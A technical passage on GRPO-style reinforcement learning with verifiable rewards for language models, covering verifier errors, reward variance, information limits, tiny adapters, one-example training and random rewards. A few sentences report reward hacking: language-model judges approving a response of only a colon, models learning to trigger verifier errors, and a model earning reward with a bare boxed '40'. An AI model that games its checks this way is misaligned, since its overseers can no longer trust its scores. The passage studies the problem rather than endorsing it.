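Random verifier errors multiply the gap in average reward between strategies by $J$. In the earlier example, step-by-step work succeeded 40 percentage points more often than guessing. If the verifier makes each kind of error 10% of the time, $J$ is 0.8 and the gap in reward falls from 0.4 to 0.32. Step-by-step work then needs about 14 updates to catch up instead of 11. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards turns the gap into $J/\sigma$. In the paper's model of training, accuracy rises when $J$ is positive, has no systematic trend when $J$ is zero, and falls when $J$ is negative. The paper reports the same reversal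 in training runs on Python programming.

Information theory offers another measure of accuracy, the number of bits that one mark carries about whether the answer is correct. If half the answers are correct and the verifier errs with probability $e$ in both directions, that number is

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A perfect verifier gives 1 bit per mark, one that errs 10% of the time gives about 0.53, and one that errs half the time gives none. An error rate of 10% therefore removes nearly half of the information, but it shrinks the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers by only a fifth. The number of bits also doesn't show whether the marks favour right or wrong answers. A verifier that errs 90% of the time also gives about 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew its error rate could reverse every mark. GRPO doesn't reverse them, so it would push the model towards wrong answers.

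The value of $J$ depends on what the reward is meant to measure. Suppose it is meant to measure sound reasoning, and the verifier grades every final answer correctly. In the notation of Wen and colleagues' theorem, a sound chain of thought earns the reward with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with probability $\beta$, so $J=\alpha-\beta$. Their condition that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ therefore means that $J$ is positive. If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the verifier has a $J$ of 1 for answers but only 0.4 for reasoning.

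The formula also treats all wrong answers alike and all correct answers alike, but real verifiers don't. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Some language-model judges approve a response that contains only a colon. A model can learn to produce whatever triggers such an error, so an error rate that was low before training may rise during it.

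### Spread

For a question with pass rate $p$, an accurate reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. With $G$ rollouts, the probability that all of them score alike, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Variance | All 8 rollouts score alike | All 16 score alike | Groups of 8 needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% | under 0.01% | 1.0 |
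| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% | 1.8 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 13 |

The spread of rewards also affects the size of a mixed group's update. Bay and Yearick prove that if $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the GRPO update equals the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. That multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight rollouts, it is 0.5 with four successes and 0.33 with one. A lone success gets a large advantage, but the group's multiplier is still smaller because only one rollout succeeded.

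Bay and Yearick applied the formula for how often all scores in a group are identical to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups would provide no training signal with eight attempts per group, and 17% would provide none with 64. They say the 11% of problems with no successes or no failures would provide no signal at any group size, but 64 attempts can't establish that, because a model with a true pass rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 more than half the time.

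High reward variance doesn't guarantee useful feedback. A binary reward assigned by coin flip has a variance of 0.25, the maximum possible. Rewarding correct answers on the longest chains in Ran-Milo and colleagues' task gives the same variance, because an unreliable model reaches the right end half the time by luck.

### Keeping pass rates near one half

DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups with identical scores, saves computation in the update but not in generation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the trainer must have a group's scores before dropping it. Filtering also doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In one comparison in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 70.6% with filtering and 71.2% without.

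Larger groups are another option, but they take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the expected update of a very large group takes 11 rollouts when the pass rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

Other methods select questions of medium difficulty. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reviews LILO, which generates a few rollouts for each question in a large pool and trains on the questions with the highest $p(1-p)$. It also reviews GRESO, which uses past results instead of trial rollouts. The longer a question's recent run of identical scores, the more likely GRESO is to skip it. But past results can be scarce. In the 250-step runs that the paper considers, questions came up at most 0.21 times on average, so most had no history.

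Pass rates also change as the model learns. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. For 55% of the problems, the measured rate varied by at least 25 percentage points, although some of that variation must be sampling noise.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, keep the question but change where the rollout starts. If one or two of eight rollouts succeed, they have the model continue from the opening of a successful rollout, which raises its chance of success. If six or seven succeed, they have it continue from the opening of a failed one. A controller adjusts the length of the opening to keep the new pass rate close to 50%. The update applies only to the tokens the model writes after the opening, so the opening gets no credit for the new result.

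They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, and on the 2025 AIME. The baseline already discarded groups with identical scores. The table gives the time each method took to reach about the baseline's best score:

| Model and test | Baseline | With replayed openings | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 133.1 hours | 66.3 hours | 2.01× |
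| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 268.0 hours | 172.9 hours | 1.55× |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 49.5 hours | 29.5 hours | 1.68× |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 45.4 hours | 36.9 hours | 1.23× |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of mixed groups per step rose from 25.9 to 36.7 in a batch of 64. The software tasks also run faster when the model doesn't have to write the opening itself, so part of the speed-up is unrelated to the pass rate. Final performance improved less than speed did, with the model's best score rising from 27.4% to 29.5%.

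Helping the model with hard questions accounted for only part of the effect. On the mathematics questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's training score peaked after 211 steps with the baseline, 186 steps when only the hard groups got a new opening, and 110 steps when the easy groups did too. A version with openings of fixed length produced the most mixed groups but took 131 steps to peak, so the number of mixed groups doesn't fully measure progress either.

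A pass rate near 50% gives the clearest contrast between rewards, but how much a model learns from a question also depends on what its successful rollouts contain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy and medium questions gave better results than training on the full set, which also included questions the model had failed in all eight trial attempts. When the researchers trained on one hard question at a time, some questions helped and others left the model worse than before. On one harmful question, a geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing the boxed number 40 with no reasoning.

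Models also learn hard questions slowly for other reasons. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that having fewer mixed groups didn't explain the slow progress on hard questions. Conversely, a model can improve on questions that contribute nothing to its training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the model improved as much on software tasks it never saw in training as on those it trained on.

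### Density

If a rollout of $|o|$ tokens receives $m$ separate signals, the density is $m/|o|$ signals per token. A 2,000-token solution has a density of 0.0005 if it receives a single mark, and 0.005 if each of its ten steps receives one. GRPO copies the final mark to all 2,000 tokens, but these identical copies count as only one signal.

Density matters because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't identify where a solution went wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time independently, and the answer is correct only if every step is. The solution succeeds 35% of the time. Of the correct steps, 61% are in failed solutions, and GRPO penalises them along with the mistakes. With 30 steps, that share rises to 95%. The model can still learn which steps are right, but only from many rollouts.

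Marking each of the ten steps separately would provide 4.7 bits per rollout, compared with 0.93 for the final mark alone. This assumes every step is marked correctly, and judging a step is usually harder than checking a final answer. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues generally for frequent, detailed rewards in tasks with long sequences of actions, where delayed feedback makes it hard to link an action to its result.

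### Why a perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the relation between accuracy and spread in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a trained reward model gives each response a score that stands in for human preferences. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

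They prove a lower bound on training time. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward under the starting model, averaged over the training questions. The time a policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises by a factor of ten. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. It holds because the gradient is close to zero when likely responses have nearly equal scores. The higher derivatives are also close to zero, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

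Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose there are 100 possible responses. One reward model ranks all of them correctly but gives almost the same score to every response the language model is likely to write. Another gives the best response a much higher score than the rest and ranks the other 99 in reverse order. The second reward model gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, an accuracy of 2%, but the language model trained with it quickly learns to give the best response, provided that response isn't too rare at the start.

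The best reward also depends on the model that learns from it. Suppose two responses, A and B, are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high reward only to A and another only to B. A language model that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a language model that sometimes writes B and almost never writes A, even if both language models start with the same average quality. Razin and colleagues prove their results about accuracy and different starting models only for a simplified policy with one adjustable score per response, and they assume exact gradients.

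The researchers used a high-quality reward model to simulate the true reward. They trained five less accurate reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of these six rewards and with the simulated true reward.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
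|---|---|---|
| trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the questions), training on one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across rewards, the improvement in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are rough, since they come from very few rewards.

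The advantage of an inaccurate reward is also temporary. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising earlier under the imperfect reward models and could fall as the language model exploited their mistakes. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was so inaccurate that the true reward didn't rise to match.

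Unlike these reward models, answer checkers give only 0 or 1, so their scores can't be compressed, and the variance depends on the pass rate. On a set of competition problems, rewards may vary a lot for a strong model and hardly at all for a weak one, even though the checker is equally accurate for both. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo a uniform compression of scores but can't create a difference in a group where every rollout fails.

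### Informativeness for a particular learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a measure that takes the learner into account. They ask how good the learner would be after one update with a given reward. For a simple learner this leads to

$$I(R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(A(s,a)-\bar A(s)\big)\big(R(s,a)-\bar R(s)\big)\Big]$$

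The average is over the situations $s$ and actions $a$ that occur under the learner's current policy $\pi$. $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage according to an expert policy, $R(s,a)$ is its reward, and the bars mark averages over the learner's own actions. The factor $\mu(s)$ is how often the expert visits the situation.

The product is positive when better-than-average actions receive above-average rewards, which is a form of accuracy. It also depends on how much the reward varies between actions, and is zero if every action receives the same reward. It uses only the immediate reward, so a reward that arrives only at the goal contributes nothing in earlier situations.

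For example, a learner might face a single choice between a good action, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad one, which earns 0 and has an advantage lower by 1. If the learner takes the good action with probability $q$, the formula gives $2q^2(1-q)^2$. This is 0.125 at $q=0.5$, about 0.016 at $q=0.1$ and about 0.0002 at $q=0.01$. The same error-free reward is therefore over 600 times more informative at $q=0.5$ than at $q=0.01$.

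Devidze and colleagues used the measure to redesign the reward as the learner improved, with constraints that kept the expert's behaviour optimal. They tested it on two small navigation tasks that originally gave a reward only at the goal. Learners reached good behaviour faster than with the original reward or a redesigned reward that stayed fixed, especially when they started with different poor policies. The method needs an expert policy that already solves or nearly solves the task, which limits its use on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

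### Giving hard questions more weight

Another way to handle differences in difficulty is to change how much each question counts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate $p$. Pre-training maximises the logarithm of a probability. If reinforcement learning maximised the average of $\log p$, each question's gradient would be

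$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

A question with a pass rate of 1% would then count 50 times as much as one with a pass rate of 50%, for the same change in $p$. The logarithm can be written as a series:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. Their method, MaxRL, uses the first $T$ terms, and $T$ grows with the number of rollouts. Extra rollouts therefore change what the method maximises as well as reducing noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives formulas for the weight on $\nabla p$, which lead to these values for 16 rollouts ($T=15$ in the practical version):

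| Pass rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO (large groups) | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Full logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives hard questions extra weight, but it does the same for questions the model has almost mastered. MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With two successes in eight, each success gets an advantage of +3 and each failure −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. A group with no successes still contributes nothing.

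Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics questions. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single answers and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k. But a small model trained repeatedly on GSM8K did better with GRPO early on, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30 passes through the questions.

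Giving hard questions more weight also gives the verifier's mistakes more weight. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, so that $J$ is 0.99. On a question with a 50% pass rate, about 1% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. On a question with a 1% pass rate, about half are wrong, and MaxRL gives that question seven times as much weight.

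## How can so few bits of reward change a model so much?

A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts, so it supplied at most 5.3 million bits (about 660 kilobytes) of information on which answers were correct. That is little information for a model with about 685 billion parameters, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose fivefold during training.

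### Marks compared with worked answers

Supervised learning gets much more out of each example when the model is weak. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, seeing that answer supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, a measure of how surprising it was. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a mark for its own attempt. The average information in that mark is at most the entropy of the pass rate:

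$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from one mark, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The top row roughly describes an untrained model that picks one token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Such a model would need about 100,000 attempts to earn one reward. The columns aren't quite comparable, so the higher figure for reinforcement learning in the bottom row doesn't show that it has an advantage. The 0.15 is the surprise when the likely answer is right, while the 0.47 is an average that also includes the larger surprise of an occasional failure.

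Long rollouts spread this information even more thinly. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training, while a rollout of over 10,000 tokens with a single reward at the end supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long software tasks may take a million tokens, which lowers the figure to less than 0.000001 bits per token.

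Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens. Storing 3 bits per token would require each parameter to hold about 30 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Full training stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could hold only about 0.4 bits per training token, which means much of the information pre-training offers can't end up in the model. Even at this lower figure, pre-training and reinforcement learning still differ by a factor of thousands.

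### Storing the update in a small adapter

If the rewards supply so little information, a few parameters should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and the adapter's rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and the number of rows in $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

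The lab trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, so it can hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, an estimate the lab took from earlier work. Tan and colleagues later measured 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter for rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models, so the estimate was reasonable.

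With a suitable learning rate, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within experimental noise. The lab also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger set of harder problems. The small adapters and full training progressed almost identically, and in both cases the model began to backtrack and check its work.

The one-bit limit comes from the form of the policy gradient. Apart from the advantage, everything in the update depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so the update can't contain more information about which answers are correct than the advantage does. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that also train the model to predict its environment.

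The rewards usually reveal less than one bit per rollout. Two rollouts that give the same answer to the same question must get the same reward, so the second reward adds no information. The rewards for a question can't reveal more than its correct answer, however many rollouts the model writes. If each of the 10,000 reference answers took 10 bits to specify, the limit for the MATH run would be 100,000 bits instead of 320,000.

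This limits what reinforcement learning can teach. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training answers of a simple task and trained the same adapter with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none, because the model rarely or never wrote the secret and so was almost never rewarded for it. A model guessing at random would need about 100 million attempts to hit an eight-digit number.

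### Gains from 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. They start by splitting each weight matrix into its strongest components with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, keeps the two strongest parts and learns only how to recombine them:

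$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the decomposition and stay fixed. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, two by two in the main experiments. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and groups of weight matrices can share them, so a few numbers can adjust every layer. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 word problems of GSM8K, with three passes and four rollouts per problem:

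| Trained parameters | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training even a single parameter added about 4 points. The run produced 90,000 marks, but a change that fit in 208 bits gave most of the improvement.

The size of that improvement is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained 7-billion-parameter model a score of 88.2% on GSM8K, which Morris and colleagues took from another group's evaluation. With 13 parameters trained on harder problems, the model scores 91.8% in that table, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The two groups probably used different prompts or scored answers differently, because the starting scores for the 3-billion-parameter model show a similar gap. The table gives it 76.0% before training, but elsewhere the paper describes a rise to 70% as a gain of over 10 points, which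 implies a starting score below 60%. If the prompts or scoring did differ, part of the 15 points came from learning to answer in the way the test expected.

On harder tests, the model trained on 8,523 difficult competition problems scored as follows:

| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
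| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| all 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

The scores for the untrained and fully trained models again come from the other group, so it is safer to compare the three adapters with each other. On average, the adapter with 13 parameters scored within 4.5 points of the one with 100,352.

The starting model also matters. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get close to their best performance.

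The GRPO and supervised fine-tuning runs are hard to compare because they differed in both the kind of feedback and the source of the training text. GRPO trained the model on its own text, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions from elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, with the same tiny adapter, would separate the effects of these two differences.

A 26-byte update also has little room to memorise training questions. Suppose an update fits into $b$ bits and the model trains on $n$ independent questions. A standard result in learning theory says that, with probability $1-\delta$, accuracy on new questions falls below accuracy on the training questions by at most

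$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 208 bits, 7,500 questions and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters, it gives far more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive similar guarantees. The simple formula above fails if the training questions were already in the pre-training data.

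### Training on one question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the number of training questions instead of the number of parameters. The last step of one question, a word problem about wind pressure on a sail, is to calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated 1,024 rollouts for the same question.

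| Training questions | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| the wind-pressure question | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| one geometry question | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 1,209 questions, including both | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The reference answer to the wind-pressure question is 12.8, which the base model gave in 6.3% of its samples. Seeing that answer would supply about 4 bits by the formula for supervised learning. A run of 1,500 steps produces about 1.5 million marks, but together they can't provide more information than this one answer. The answer is also slightly off, since the cube root is closer to 12.7, which the base model gave 58% of the time. Using 12.7 as the reference answer worked about as well.

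Accuracy on the training question approached 100% within 100 steps, but the average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group is correct, so this further improvement depended on occasional mistakes. Wang and colleagues had added an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output and so causes such mistakes. A single wrong rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. After about 1,400 steps, the model began to surround its solution to the training question with unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate.

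Much of the gain came from answer format. The base model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checking program could read, right or wrong. This raised the MATH500 score to 65.4%, achieving 80% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Averaged over the six tests, it achieved two thirds of that gain.

"Format" here includes more than putting the answer in a box. When a second language model graded the answers whether or not they were boxed, the base model scored almost the same, so the grading program wasn't rejecting many correct answers. The base model also got stuck repeating itself in about 40% of its MATH500 responses. Much of what it learned seems to have been to finish a solution and stop.

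A worked example in the prompt had a similar effect without training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when its prompt included the wind-pressure question and a model-written solution, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the question.

Even the 51.0% starting score may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. They found that most of the papers had under-reported the starting model's score, and that some trained models scored below the correct baseline. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports 63.6% for the untrained model on MATH-500. The one-question model still beats that score, but its gain would fall from 28 points to about 16. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on one question raised the average score across the six tests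 by only 1.5 points, and training on the full set raised it by 2.3.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much format contributed to the gains of released models trained on ordinary sets of mathematics questions. Lyu scored the same outputs with answer-reading programs from public code and with a program that also accepts answers stated outside the box. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 22.5 points when scored with the public programs but 4.0 when scored with Lyu's, so over 80% of the apparent gain was format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, programs that look only in the box overstated the gain very little, because both the base and trained models boxed nearly all of their readable answers.

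These results are a reason for caution about claims that training on one question improves performance in other subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Scoring those outputs a second time, using Lyu's method, would show how much the answers themselves improved.

### Why a few bits can be enough

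One explanation is that reward bits are about success at the task, while most pre-training bits are about the exact wording of text. In the earlier two-strategy example, step-by-step work succeeded 60% of the time and guessing 20%. Ten rollouts of each are usually enough to show which is better. If step-by-step work makes up 10% of rollouts, collecting ten takes about 100 rollouts, which provide at most 100 bits of reward. So few bits settle a choice that affects thousands of tokens in every later answer.

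Morris and colleagues similarly argue that selection over many rollouts cancels out irrelevant features, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of an example. This fits Abdulsalam and colleagues' finding that GRPO eventually overtook imitation of successful rollouts. But reward is noisy too, since lucky guesses and neatly boxed answers also earn it.

Another explanation is that the model learned most of what it needs during pre-training, so reward only has to pick out good approaches that the model already produces. If a good approach appears in 10% of rollouts, picking it out takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If it appears in one rollout in 1,000, picking it out takes about 10 bits. Learning a language from scratch would take far more.

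A few bits of information can noticeably raise a model's accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems, and the trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, without further training, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most about 17 bits. Later word choices contributed more of the gain than the opening did.

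The model's own rollouts and the training questions also shape the update. The text of each rollout determines the direction in which it pushes the parameters. The reward sets only how strong that push is and whether it makes the text more or less likely. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the size of an update without adding any information about correctness.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on just the last step of the wind-pressure question, which asks for $\sqrt[3]{2048}$. The reference answer was the same, but the average score reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% after training on the full question. The full question requires several steps, so the model's rollouts contained more kinds of reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

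The one-bit limit therefore restricts how much the result can depend on which answers are correct. If we fix the starting model, the questions and every random choice, and change only the marks, training on $k$ right-or-wrong marks can produce at most $2^k$ different models. One mark allows only two possible models, but both could behave very differently from the starting model. A random reward carries no information about correctness, but it still changes the parameters, so the one-bit limit doesn't rule out a change in behaviour.

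### Does a low information rate make learning narrow?

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite its low information rate because it concentrates on a few tasks. Pre-training improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, and Ord expects reinforcement learning to do this much less. He cites DeepMind's Atari agents as a precedent, since training them on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord presents this explanation as a hypothesis. He notes that the estimates behind it are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are more valuable than others.

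The argument is strong for factual knowledge, as the planted secrets show, but weaker for general habits, because a habit such as checking one's work may take only a few bits to select and still help with many subjects. Lyu's results are mixed. Most of the apparent gain outside mathematics disappeared for the four 7-billion-parameter models, but almost all of it was in the answers themselves for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe.

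## Why can random rewards improve some models?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a model can improve even when its rewards are random. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical pre-training, and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 300 steps, the model's MATH-500 score had risen by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to about 71%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

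Other rewards with a weak connection to correctness also worked:

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | not given here |
| a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 produced similar gains at different speeds, even though at 0.001 only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain any reward. A probability of zero had no effect.

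Most other models didn't benefit from random rewards. Llama models mostly showed no change or got worse, and OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with true rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve with random rewards, but took over 100 steps to start. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing new training methods on several model families, with random rewards as a control.

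### Code that nobody runs

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to work out the results itself. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%, and accuracy rose too.

Shao and colleagues also used prompts and rewards to encourage writing code directly, and accuracy rose significantly. This supports their view that training amplifies a useful habit from pre-training. It would also explain why other models don't benefit, since *Spurious Rewards* finds that Llama and OLMo either don't write code or do worse when they write it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of the training just gets the Qwen models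 to use code more.

However, the increase in code is too small to explain the whole gain. If 90% of answers contained code and both accuracy rates stayed the same, the overall score would be 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0, or 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer contained code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

Part of the improvement may come from an unusually low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The gain from random rewards would be about 7 points if measured from the 63.6% that Morris and colleagues report for the untrained model.

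### Why the updates should cancel out

With coin-flip rewards, every rollout in a group has the same expected advantage, which must be zero because a group's advantages sum to zero. Without clipping, the update for a question $q$ is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g]=0$$

The average is zero regardless of what the rollouts contain or how often the coin gives a reward. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because the division applies equally to all the rollouts. In terms of verifier errors, a random reward has a $J$ of zero.

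An average of zero doesn't mean that the model stays where it is. Someone who takes 500 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends up about 22 steps from the start. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that for fair coin flips the spread of the updates is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

where $F$ depends on the model and the question. The rewards don't favour any direction, but the model and the questions determine in which directions the parameters wander most.

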